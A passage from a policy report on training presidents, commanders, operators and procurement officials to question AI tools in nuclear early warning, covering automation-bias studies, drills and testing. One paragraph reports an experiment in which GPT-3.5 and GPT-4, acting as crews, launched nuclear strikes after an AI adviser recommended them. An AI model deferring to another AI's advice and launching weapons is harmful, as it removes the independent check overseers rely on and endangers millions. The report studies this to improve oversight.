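Cognitive forcing can also have drawbacks. One version makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to do this, which may be one reason they so rarely accepted a correction. In a warning centre, answering first would also use up some of the few minutes available.

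*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations of a machine's recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A display that shows the original infrared image beside the software's conclusion may therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining that conclusion.

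Showing how uncertain a system is might keep people from trusting it too much, and the Pentagon wants a confidence score with every alert from its planned threat-detection software. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of showing uncertainty. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

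Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the internet or open the links provided, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. A single score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The scores came from the language model, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong. Well-calibrated scores might have worked better, but engineers have no past nuclear attacks to calibrate a warning system against. The way an AI words its uncertainty may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it began with "I'm not sure, but...", while a more impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

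The most encouraging trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), asked 72 doctors to assess six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average judgment of three other language models.

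The doctors with these extra cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. All 72 doctors had received AI training, so the result shows that a display can help people whom training has not fully protected. Qazi and colleagues tested the cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

The method would be harder to use in a warning system. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted, but models trained on the same simulations could all classify a false alarm as real, which would make the crew more confident in it.

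A second model also has to make its own assessment before it sees the first model's answer. Tao ran the simulated crisis with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people, ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. When an AI adviser that had always been reliable recommended a strike, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now old and ten runs is a small sample, but the result shows how one AI's mistake can spread to another that is supposed to check it.

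Even so, of these remedies, only the one Qazi and colleagues tested has been shown in a randomised comparison to improve trained professionals' decisions. The evidence for practice with failures is one small experiment, and most of its participants had no relevant expertise. The evidence for general knowledge of AI is a set of conflicting correlations and a trial in which every doctor had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Either kind of training could still prove valuable, and a crew would need some training to understand what a second opinion meant.

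The experiments are also an imperfect guide to nuclear warning because the advice was wrong so often. The planted errors affected half of the recommendations in the trials with doctors and 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram study. A crew might use a good filter for months without noticing a mistake, and long periods of success tend to make people less watchful. Reports of an actual attack pose the opposite problem, because they are so likely to be false that a crew could habitually dismiss them.

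A better display also helps only the people who look at it. The president would learn of a disagreement between two models, or between the software and the crew, only if someone on the conference call mentioned it.

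## What should each decision-maker know?

Technological literacy means understanding a tool well enough to question its output, know its limits and decide when to use it. How much a person needs to understand depends on the decision they have to make. A president, for example, does not need to know how engineers train a neural network, nor does a satellite operator need to judge whether the country can safely wait for more evidence.

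The US Department of Defense (DoD) already defines some jobs by what their holders should know. DoD's *AI Innovation Leader* does this for one such job, including how people develop and operate AI, what it can and cannot do, and what staff, contracts and money an AI programme needs. A comparable public list for the people who receive a nuclear warning is hard to find, so the requirements in the table are inferred from how these tools fail and who is in a position to notice.

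### Requirements by role

| Role | Decision about the tool | Must understand | Must be able to | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to accept the software's label on a track or alert | What real and false signals look like, and where this tool tends to fail | Read the raw data, override the label, report a doubt quickly | The network's design; the chance of war |
| Commander who assesses the warning | Whether the reports add up to an attack | Which reports share sensors, software or training data; how rare attacks are | Get a separate reading from each kind of sensor; switch to a backup procedure | Individual tracks; the choice of response |
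| Adviser | How much weight the assessment deserves | What a confidence score means; where people or sensors disagree | Explain the main doubt in two or three sentences | Diagnosing the fault |
| Head of state | Whether to act on the warning or wait for more evidence | That a confident warning can be wrong; what waiting would cost | Ask for independent evidence and invite disagreement | How the software works; the arithmetic |
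| Minister or legislator | Whether to allow the tool, and for which tasks | The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks; how a tool's role can grow | Demand evidence, limit or refuse a use, fund testing and training | Detailed test methods |
| Procurement official | What the contract requires and whether to accept the product | How training data and test conditions limit a supplier's claims | Write measurable requirements, secure access to data, reject a product | How much risk of war is acceptable |

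Some people hold two of these roles. The US secretary of defense, for example, sets policy on AI in peacetime and joins the conference call during a suspected attack, so the secretary needs the knowledge of both a minister and an adviser.

Operators need the most detailed knowledge, but only of their own tool. Studying a collection of its past mistakes would probably teach them more than a general course on AI. They also need time and permission to use what they know. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an operator who overrides the software takes the blame if the override proves wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software.

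Press reports describe software systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. One unnamed source described spending about 20 seconds on each target that one system had marked, although that system reportedly made mistakes in about 10 per cent of cases. Another source, who worked with a different system, said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If these accounts are right, better training on the software's limits would have changed little. A commander who wants crews to question a warning tool has to give them time to do so and must not punish them for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

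Commanders need to know how the parts of the system connect. A commander who sees two matching reports has to know whether they come from two sensors or from one piece of software that merged the data. Nobody can work that out during an alarm, so the commander must learn it beforehand, and again whenever engineers change the system.

Ministers and legislators need to watch how a tool is used after they approve it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, warns of "function creep", in which a support tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. It recommends new testing and new political approval before that happens. For example, software that sorts satellite pictures for analysts could later start ranking threats for commanders, without anyone having decided that it should. Ministers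 and legislators are also responsible for funding. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, warn that planners who do not understand new technologies may fail to budget for making them safe and reliable.

Procurement officials need to know how to write these concerns into a contract. In October 2020, DoD began a pilot course for 84 staff who buy equipment or write requirements, to teach them about AI and how to specify it. A useful contract states how many launches the tool may miss, under which conditions, and how many real launches the trial must include. If it only asks for "high accuracy", the supplier can choose a flattering test.

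### How much does a head of state need to learn?

Decision-makers need practice and "a good grasp of the technologies", concludes *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021). The paper reports on a January 2021 workshop at which the European Leadership Network brought together former high-level nuclear decision-makers and serving officials to discuss how new technologies could affect their work. It reaches this conclusion despite the most obvious objection to asking leaders to learn about AI, which is that they have very little time. One participant found it "stunning" how many decisions a national leader must make "in a ridiculously short time".

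Leaders can learn beforehand what they will have no time to learn during an alarm. In a crisis, they may have time to ask only one or two questions, which is a reason to choose those questions in advance and find out what the possible answers would mean.

A short briefing could also do harm, since people who know a little about AI may trust it more than people who know nothing about it. This is a good reason to leave out the usual introduction to neural networks, which could make a president feel that they understand the system without enabling them to check it. The hour would be better spent on two or three false alarms, including how convincing each one looked and what showed it was false. The president should also learn why a confident report of an attack can still be unlikely to be true. It is not known whether such a narrow briefing would avoid overconfidence, but an experiment could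 test this.

A third objection is that good advisers matter more than a literate leader. There is evidence that advisers matter a great deal. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min et al., 2024) examines 2,685 foreign policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It estimates how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was, meaning how inclined to favour force or confrontation. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict the more hawks dominated a discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings.

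The study concerns advisers' attitudes to conflict and does not show that technically skilled advisers improve decisions. It also gives a president reason for caution, because an adviser who expects war may present an uncertain warning as a firm one. Some political scientists argue that leaders' own experience affects how well they can monitor expert advisers and seek out different views. A president who knows nothing about the warning system would struggle to tell which of two disagreeing generals had the better evidence.

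If a government could train only one group thoroughly, it should probably choose the commanders and advisers who join the conference calls. They can learn enough to find a flaw in the warning, and they are in a position to point it out, but they may need to be asked. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop observed that groups find it hard to reopen a question once they seem to agree. A president can help by asking who disagrees, which requires no technical knowledge.

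### Questions to ask when an alarm arrives

Five questions cover most of the failures that someone could still catch during an alarm:

- Which sensors detected this, and which should have detected it but did not?
- Does one model process the data from both kinds of sensor?
- Has the system met conditions like these before, in testing or in use?
- What does the raw data show without the software's labels?
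- What happens if we wait for the next piece of evidence?

No single person should ask all five questions. Suppose infrared satellites detect bright heat sources in a remote part of another country during a tense week. The software reports four missiles with 96 per cent confidence, and the commander's screen shows that radar has confirmed them.

The operator asks what the raw data shows. The infrared images contain four bright sources, but cloud makes their movement hard to follow. The operator also knows that the software's test records include no launches from this area. The operator passes on the alert at once and mentions both problems.

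The commander asks whether one model feeds both reports, and calls the radar crew. Their own display shows only a faint return, which they would not normally report. The software that merges the data counted it as a missile because it was close to the infrared track. So the commander has one uncertain report and a weak hint from radar, although the screen shows two confirmations. If the missiles are real, another radar should have a clear view of them in five minutes.

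The adviser asks what the commanders would conclude without the software's score, and whether any of them disagrees. The adviser then tells the president that satellites have detected something hot, that radar has not independently confirmed it, that the satellite crew has doubts, and that better evidence should arrive in five minutes.

The consequences of a president waiting five minutes before responding to a warning depend mainly on the country's forces. If submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, waiting puts some land-based missiles at risk but leaves the country able to respond. The president can use the time to move to safety, check communications and try to reach the other government.

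The answers to these questions should be able to strengthen a warning as well as weaken it. If the images had shown four clear missile plumes, and the radar crew had reported four tracks before any software merged the data, everyone in the chain would have had good reason to take the alarm more seriously. An officer who asks the questions only to find a reason to dismiss the alarm will eventually dismiss a real one.

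This works only if the answers are ready. The operator needs one-touch access to the raw images, the commander needs a direct line to each sensor crew, and the president needs to have discussed the risks of waiting long before the alarm. Even then, the evidence may still be unclear when the five minutes are up. But the president would at least know that the "two confirmations" were really a single one, which greatly changes the estimated probability of an attack.

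### Questions to ask before buying or deploying a tool

Ministers, legislators and procurement officials have months to decide, so their list can be longer. Several of the questions below are adapted from the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*, a checklist governments can use to examine their own nuclear systems. It covers six technologies, including AI, cyber weapons and deepfakes, and pairs each recommended safeguard with questions about whether the state has put it into practice. Others come from the Federation's roundtable and the known weaknesses of deep learning.

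- What exact task will the tool do, and what may it never do?
- What can it do that the present system, or a simpler tool, cannot?
- How many real examples did it learn from, and what did simulations supply?
- How well did it perform in conditions that were absent from its training data?
- If it reduces false alarms, how many more real launches will it miss?
- How often have past alerts with a given confidence score proved correct?
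- Does it share software, training data or a supplier with the system that is supposed to check it?
- Did the testers measure how well crews performed with the tool, or only how well the tool performed alone?
- How long does it take an operator to check an output, and does the warning timeline allow for that?
- What would show that crews had begun to rely on it too much?
- If it fails, what replaces it, and have crews practised working without it?
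- Who can change the model after delivery, and which changes require new tests?
- Who must approve a new use?
- Does the budget cover testing, training and later reviews as well as the purchase?
- Who answers for a mistake?

The question about checking time matters because checking can cancel out the time a tool saves, as Amoroso and colleagues argue. A minister should therefore compare the whole process, from the first detection to a checked assessment, with and without the tool. A tool that processes data 30 seconds faster but needs an extra minute of checking delays the warning by 30 seconds, though it may still be worth using if it makes the assessment more accurate.

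Officials also need to insist on evidence in the answers. Many questions in the European Leadership Network's checklist are about how "comprehensive", "robust" or "effective" a state's measures are. The checklist does not define a passing answer, so a government assessing itself can always reply that its measures are very comprehensive. A question such as "how many real launches did the trial include?" is harder to evade, because the answer is a number that someone else can check.

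A poor answer does not always rule out a purchase. The Federation suggests starting with tasks where failures are easier to manage, such as maintenance or initial image sorting. A tool with too little test data for missile warning might still predict well when a radar will need a new part.

### What published proposals ask of political leaders

The published proposals all recommend teaching people to question the software as well as operate it. In 2021, Anand and colleagues called for "detailed and comprehensive" training for military personnel, starting while the system is still in development. The European Leadership Network's checklist goes further by calling for operators to learn about automation bias and the limits of their tools, practise in realistic simulations and take regular tests of their skill. Amoroso and colleagues want training to build "reflective skepticism" and correct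 misconceptions about AI that come from marketing.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the proposals are not fully independent. Bianco co-wrote the 2021 paper with nine others and the Network's 2024 report with Paul, who also co-wrote the 2026 report on bias. The proposals also rest on expert judgment and workshops, not on trials of the training they recommend.

The recommendations for political leaders are much less demanding. The 2021 paper calls for technologically literate decision-makers, but it recommends training only for operators and other military personnel. It advises decision-makers to be cautious about where they use deep learning, without explaining what they would need to know to judge a particular case.

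The checklist has a similar gap. For nuclear decision-makers and defence planners, it recommends awareness campaigns and "continuous learning", but none of the simulations or tests it recommends for operators. Bianco and Paul say that military personnel may suffer from a "lack of training" and decision-makers from a "lack of understanding". Under these recommendations, a government could discover that an operator was unprepared, but would have no similar way to find out whether a president was. Although no official could remove an elected leader for failing a test, the leader's staff could run a private exercise to see whether he or she asked for independent evidence.

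Pogrebna and Paul's 2026 report focuses more on how leaders think. Groups went through the same simulated crisis three times. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third added warnings at points where bias might affect a decision. Participants identified seven biases, including overconfidence, the belief that leaders can control escalation, and the assumption that an adversary always acts in bad faith.

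The most useful finding for literacy is that few groups identified moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed, how its data were limited or how anyone would detect an error in its reasoning. The participants included analysts, former military advisers and technology developers, so knowledge alone may not prompt the right questions under pressure. The evidence is modest, since the participants were not heads of state and Pogrebna and Paul give no measured comparison of the three rounds. They also chose not to make recommendations, so they leave open who should ask such questions.

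Amoroso and colleagues set the most demanding standard, "meaningful human control". It requires decision-makers to be able to judge whether the software has interpreted its data correctly, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. A person's formal approval of what the software suggests is not enough to meet this standard.

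No president could do all of this in ten minutes, so the standard is more realistic if it applies to the whole chain of command. Operators and commanders can judge whether the software has read the data correctly, advisers can filter its recommendations, and the president can concentrate on the consequences of acting or waiting. Amoroso and colleagues call for clear responsibilities along that chain, but they do not divide the standard this way. None of these proposals specifies what a head of state should ask during an alarm, or what they can safely leave to others.

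### What developers need to know about nuclear operations

Developers have gaps in their knowledge too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says that the people who build the most advanced AI seldom know how nuclear forces operate, and that many of the people who run those forces or make nuclear policy do not understand the AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable reached the same conclusion in February and called it a translation problem. They said policymakers often knew too little about AI to write precise rules, and developers knew too little about nuclear command to anticipate how their systems might behave in a crisis. These are specialists' impressions, and nobody appears to have measured the gap.

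A capable developer could still cause trouble by not knowing how early warning works. Merging infrared and radar data early may improve accuracy in tests, but it removes a safeguard that a developer unfamiliar with dual phenomenology would not know about. One panellist at the roundtable argued that slowness can help calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy, whereas a developer might assume that a faster alert is always better. The format of a message can also matter, as it did with NORAD's test messages in 1980.

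To avoid such mistakes, developers need to know who receives an alert, what that person does next, how long it takes, which sensors must remain separate, and how much worse some errors are than others. They do not need to see war plans. The Federation recommends regular technical briefings, shared incident reports, and exercises in which developers and operators look for weaknesses together. An operator could show a developer which warnings the crew ignores at the end of a long shift, and the developer could explain which conditions the model has never encountered.

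## How could states build and keep this knowledge?

Nuclear-armed states already hold exercises, run staff colleges and brief their leaders, so they could teach much of this knowledge through those channels. But the channels were mostly built for other purposes, and there is very little evidence on whether any of them improves decisions about machine warnings.

### Exercises in which the software fails

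Every year U.S. Strategic Command tests its crews and commanders in an exercise called Global Thunder. The 2025 exercise began on 21 October and involved units from across the nuclear forces (U.S. Strategic Command, 2025). Planners already include communications failures in the exercise. Breaking Defense (2017) described how hacking, jamming or simulated nuclear explosions may stop reports and orders from getting through, until the last working command post is an aircraft.

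The practice goes back at least to the late 1970s, when the US secretary of defense, Harold Brown, proposed a drill with a "loss of sensors". The Joint Staff wrote another in which saboteurs cut the warning satellites' links to the ground, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2024.

In all these exercises the failure is obvious, because a screen goes dark or a line goes dead. Faulty AI would keep producing plausible output. To practise for that, planners would need to simulate faults such as a display that shows two confirmations when only one sensor has detected anything, or a filter that discards a real missile. They would also need cases in which the software is right but the crew tends to doubt it, since people who have seen a tool fail may start to ignore it. The exercise should run on equipment separate from the live warning system, because simulated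 attack data reached NORAD's live screens in 1979.

Most of the extra cost would come from simulated sensor data and an isolated copy of the software, though no public estimate exists. Senior officials should also take part, since an exercise is one of the few occasions when they are all available. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving them in testing the systems they will rely on.

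### How often have leaders practised?

American presidents have rarely taken part in nuclear drills. On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter joined a secret conference call about a simulated Soviet missile attack, which the National Security Archive describes as the first such drill to involve a president. The drill led officials to simplify the handbook of nuclear options, which Carter had found too complicated. According to a White House document, the planners had spent years guessing what a president would want to know, "without a single clue from the President".

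Ronald Reagan's record is less clear. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* shows that he went through a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon in November 1981. In a large exercise the following March, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president, and Reagan's staff arranged for Reagan to watch part of it and join a telephone call.

This may explain why experts disagree about which president last took part in a drill. Sharon Weiner, a professor who once worked for the Joint Staff, told a Senate subcommittee in 2021 that only Carter had ever accepted an invitation to take part and that the others had sent delegates (Pincus, 2021, *Can Congress Require the President to be More Involved in Nuclear Drills?*). Dan Karbler, a retired lieutenant general, told CBS News he believed Reagan was the last to join an exercise, according to New Politics.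 It is unclear whether any later president did. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered participants in Carter's drill to destroy their recordings, so a lack of documents is weak evidence that a president did not take part.

Russian leaders have practised as well. Boris Yeltsin told Bill Clinton in 1997 that he had recently taken part in an exercise with the Russian nuclear briefcase, in which Russia launched a missile at the Kamchatka Peninsula, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

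After Weiner's testimony, the House Armed Services Committee proposed that every president join a large nuclear exercise in the first year of each term. Congress enacted much weaker requirements. The U.S. Code's *Participation in United States Strategic Command strategic deterrence exercises* requires the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to take part in the annual exercise until 2032. It only "encourages" the national security adviser to attend, every second year. The president need only receive a briefing on an exercise once every four years.

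The content of the drills matters as much as attendance. Carter's drill and the 1982 exercise both simulated a real attack, so they gave practice in responding to one. Drills would be better if some of them turned out to be false alarms, because a president who has seen only simulated attacks has never practised deciding whether a warning is true, and may come to expect that it will be.

It need not take long. In 1982 the Pentagon asked Reagan for half an hour to watch the decision process.

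### A technical adviser the leader already knows

More than 20 people were on the line during Carter's drill. His deputy national security adviser later recalled that Carter, who had never met most of them, asked how he could take advice from strangers. A president would have the same problem with a technical adviser they first spoke to during an alarm.

A government could post an AI specialist to the leader's office. The closest published proposal, Sweeney's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, recommends placing AI engineers in operational units and appointing a senior leader who understands technology, operations and purchasing. That proposal is meant to help the Air Force adopt AI, and nobody seems to have tested whether an AI specialist would improve a leader's judgment of warnings.

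Keeping a specialist on duty at all hours would take at least five people, allowing for leave and illness. In peacetime, one or two specialists could do most of the useful work by learning how the warning tools fail, preparing questions for the leader to ask, and teaching the military aides who are always near the leader. The specialists should not come from a company that supplies the tools.

### Military academies and staff colleges

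Beginning with the class of 2029, all first-year West Point cadets take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI, according to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The West Point Association of Graduates' *Spring Newsletter 2026* reports that about 1,200 cadets take the course each year and describes drone development as a core part of it. Cadets who want more can take West Point's *Artificial Intelligence Minor*.

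The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, has added four short modules on generative AI. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, from the U.S. Army, describes an elective for mid-career officers on how AI models are built and trained.

These courses reach many people but few who handle nuclear warnings. West Point trains officers for the Army, while the Space Force runs most of the US warning sensors. A cadet who does later assess missile attacks may not do so for 20 years, and by then the details will be out of date. Augier and Porchia argue in *AI in Military Education* that education also affects how military institutions adopt AI in the long term, which is probably the better reason to teach cadets about AI so early.

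West Point is well placed to measure how AI105 affects cadets' reactions to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues tested those reactions in May 2025, shortly before the class of 2029 arrived, so their results could serve as a baseline. If the academy teaches AI105 to half the class at a time, it could choose the halves at random and test both after the first half finishes the course and before the second half starts it.

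### Responsible-AI officers

Someone in each unit also has to keep the knowledge current. In *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), CSET proposes that military units appoint a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the officers who run their safety programmes. The officer would pass on new information about the unit's software, teach colleagues about AI, record the software's faults and users' mistakes, and report them to a higher authority. CSET also recommends thorough training for operators, exams for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units.

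A warning centre could use the officer's record of mistakes to teach new operators about cases in which its own filter had failed.

Britain has tried something similar from the top down. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of its organisations has named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These organisations include the Royal Air Force, which operates the Fylingdales warning radar, and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The senior officers set up procedures and submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence, but they do not test or certify software. Some organisations have added working-level officers like those CSET proposes, and the ministry calls this "a model for success".

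That verdict rests on the organisations' own statements. The ministry gives no figures for mistakes caught or decisions improved, and it says its responsible-AI work is at a "formative stage".

### Programmes for officials, diplomats and legislators

The best documented course on AI and nuclear weapons is for mid-career professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a course running from March to December 2026, with five days of technical training near San Francisco followed by monthly online seminars and group projects. Participants, who keep their jobs, see demonstrations of AI systems, meet the people who build them and work on cases that include early warning.

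The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants for the first cohort of its AI-nuclear policy programme, according to *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). They include members of the US military and staff of civilian agencies and national laboratories. A $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York pays for the programme. If the grant covers only this group, that is about $15,000 a person, which is cheap by military standards. The announcement does not mention any test of whether participants judge AI output better afterwards, and the selection criteria favour people close to decisions over the decision-makers themselves.

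Diplomats can apply to the accelerator, but legislators' jobs leave little room for it. Stanford University has run a general AI boot camp for congressional staff, who may be more realistic students because they often stay in their jobs longer than a member stays interested in one subject. Legislators on the defence committees could also learn from Global Thunder. They already receive by law an unedited copy of Strategic Command's report on each exercise, including any weaknesses found in how senior leaders make decisions. If planners added software failures to the exercise, the committees would see from the report how officials coped.

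### An illustrative first year

The programme below is an illustration based on these sources. No state has published one like it, and its numbers are rough guesses. It assumes a state with about 120 warning operators and a full-time team of eight: a director, two former warning officers, two machine-learning engineers, an exercise planner, a psychologist to run the tests and a technical adviser in the leader's office.

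| Month | Step | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every AI tool that affects a warning; appoint a responsible-AI officer in each unit | Director, unit commanders |
| 2 | Hold a half-hour drill that includes a false alarm | Leader and usual advisers |
| 3 | Test everyone on simulated alerts | Operators, commanders, advisers |
| 4–6 | Train half the operators, chosen at random, and all commanders | Warning officers, engineers |
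| 7 | Test all operators again, then train the other half | Psychologist, trainers |
| 8 | Hold a half-day session on buying and supervising the tools | Ministers, legislators, procurement officials, diplomats |
| 10 | Add hidden software faults to the annual exercise | Whole warning chain, with the leader for half an hour |
| 12 | Report the results and revise the course | Director, leader's office, legislature |

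The leader's drill comes early because a warning could arrive at any time and because the leader's reaction should influence what everyone else learns, as Carter's did.

Operators would have a short refresher every three months, commanders and advisers every six months, and the leader every year. A new leader would do the drill within three months of taking office. No experiment has established how quickly this kind of skill fades, so the team should retest some operators after three months and others after six, and adjust the interval.

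Operators would also retrain after any change to the model, its input data, its alarm threshold or its display. Engineers would first run the old and new versions on the same library of recorded and simulated cases. They would do this even if the overall score had not changed, because two versions can score the same and make different mistakes. If the new version missed a launch that the old one caught, or raised a new false alarm, operators would have to practise on those cases before using it. For smaller differences, a written note might be enough.

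Success would mean that operators rejected more of the software's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its correct ones. With 60 operators in each half and five wrong outputs for each operator, a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in the share of wrong outputs accepted is unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few people made most of the mistakes. The team should also record how long decisions took. A single leader is too small a sample for statistics, but an observer could note what the leader asked and whether anyone on the call mentioned the operators' doubts.

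### What could get in the way

Elections replace trained people with newcomers, who may wait a long time for a full briefing. Richard Nixon received his first full briefing on US nuclear war plans within days of taking office, but Reagan received his after 13 months, partly because he had been shot in the meantime. The handover period is a practical time to start training, since the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a White House military aide both briefed Reagan before his inauguration. Permanent staff should run the programme so that a new government inherits people who know the tools.

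Some leaders will decline to take part in the exercise. A stand-in can keep it going, but the leader then learns nothing from it. Making the exercise short and private would help, and even a reluctant leader may agree. Thomas Reed, who organised Reagan's briefings, was impressed by how promptly Reagan accepted, given his "personal distaste for the subject". If a leader still refuses, the advisers' training becomes more important.

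Destroying the record of Carter's drill protected him from leaks about how he might respond to an attack, but it also made the lessons harder to pass on. A government could keep a classified list of the problems a drill exposed and leave out what the leader decided. Instructors can do much of the teaching without secret material by using declassified false alarms and civilian software.

Finding teachers may be harder. The UK Ministry of Defence identifies a shortage of qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge in all its organisations' statements, and it has to compete with AI companies for them. Public employers can offer job security, but even that is in doubt in the United States, where the Pentagon considered ending tenure for civilian professors at the military academies in a draft memo, according to CBS News' *Pentagon weighs eliminating civilian tenure at military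 academies and reviewing all curriculum*. States could also offer part-time posts to university researchers with security clearances.

A state with few specialists may be unable to spare eight people. It could share unclassified courses with other states and assign its own experts to the one or two tools that feed most directly into the warning. If it still cannot find people to teach operators how a tool fails, it probably cannot supervise the tool either, and would be safer with simpler software.

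### Allies that rely on another state's warning

Britain has an American-built warning radar, and Denmark has one in Greenland. Canada shares command of NORAD, and Japan and South Korea receive US warning data. The leaders of all five countries could face urgent decisions based on software that another government chose, and they may not learn when the software changes.

These allies could ask for notice of model updates, places on US courses and a role in exercises where the software fails. Canada is in the strongest position because its officers work inside NORAD. An ally that receives only the finished warning needs to know whether its own sensors can confirm any of it, and whom to call if they can't. The Institute for Security and Technology made a modest start by giving preference to applicants from the United States, its allies and partners. CSET researchers have examined what Australia,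 Japan, South Korea and New Zealand can learn from NATO's use of AI decision-support systems.

### What states can do together

The most direct international commitment on training is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It says states should train personnel who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits, so they can make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. By late 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, including Britain and France but not Russia or China.

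The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether states keep to it. It also does not clearly cover a president who hears a spoken warning, because the president is not obviously using the software or approving its use. A government could therefore train all its operators and never brief the president.

States have other ways to share what they learn. The Pentagon's central AI office, the CDAO, produces training and exchanges good practice with other countries, according to its *Responsible AI*. The Dutch foreign ministry set up an international commission on military AI, GC REAIM, which published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

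Exchanges are more difficult among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) reports on confidential talks, supported by the US State Department, among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. In two tabletop exercises, participants explored how a crisis might develop if one state believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system. All five states accepted the principle of keeping "humans in the loop", though they may not have meant the same thing by it. Saltini proposed official talks between pairs of states on human control, and unofficial talks on technical questions such as how to make human oversight work in practice.

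Training would be a good topic for the unofficial talks, because experts could compare how they teach crews to recognise a false alarm without describing their own sensors. Governments may still hesitate, because an adversary who learned how crews are taught to doubt a warning might try to exploit that knowledge.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference could have given such exchanges official backing. It ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February. The next review conference is not due for about five years.

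The Political Declaration and the unofficial talks do not depend on the treaty, so they can continue. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the NPT or say they have left it, and would have needed another forum in any case. Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that Washington and Beijing might both accept. It argues that AI may be a more promising subject than traditional arms control, partly because civilian companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices. Any state could also start alone, by announcing that its leader has practised responding to a false alarm.

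## What should an independent review test?

Officials can question a warning tool sensibly only if someone has already tested how it behaves. Militaries call this work testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and suits its use. Independent reviewers would examine the supplier's and the military's TEVV, repeat the most important parts with their own data, and keep monitoring the tool once it is in service.

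*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system. Testing produces data about what the system does under stated conditions, and evaluation compares those data with stated criteria. The fielding decision also depends on military need, cost and schedule. A review should test and evaluate the system and leave the fielding decision to the government.

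### Before purchase

Reviewers should first find out what the current system gets wrong and whether simpler software could fix it. To test a filter that removes false missile tracks, they could run the existing rules, a simple statistical model and the proposed neural network on the same recorded tracks. If the network is only slightly better than the simple model, the simple model is probably the better choice, because engineers can state its limits more precisely.

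Reviewers might be unable to validate some pre-launch tools. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict international crises, and attributed this to scarce, inconsistent data and the difficulty of modelling what individual leaders will decide. AI has improved a great deal since then, but there are still few past crises to test it on. The paper proposes that British and American intelligence agencies start by sharing training and test data, and that analysts compare the outputs of several models instead of treating any of them as a finished assessment. A cautious buyer might accept software that spots changes at missile bases but refuse software that gives a probability of war.

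Reviewers also have to define failure before they see any results. A "false alarm" could be a false track on an operator's screen, a false alert to a commander or a false warning that starts a conference call, and these happen at very different rates. A detection that arrives two minutes late may have to count as a miss. Written pass marks make it harder for a supplier or a general to call a bad result acceptable afterwards.

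### Before deployment

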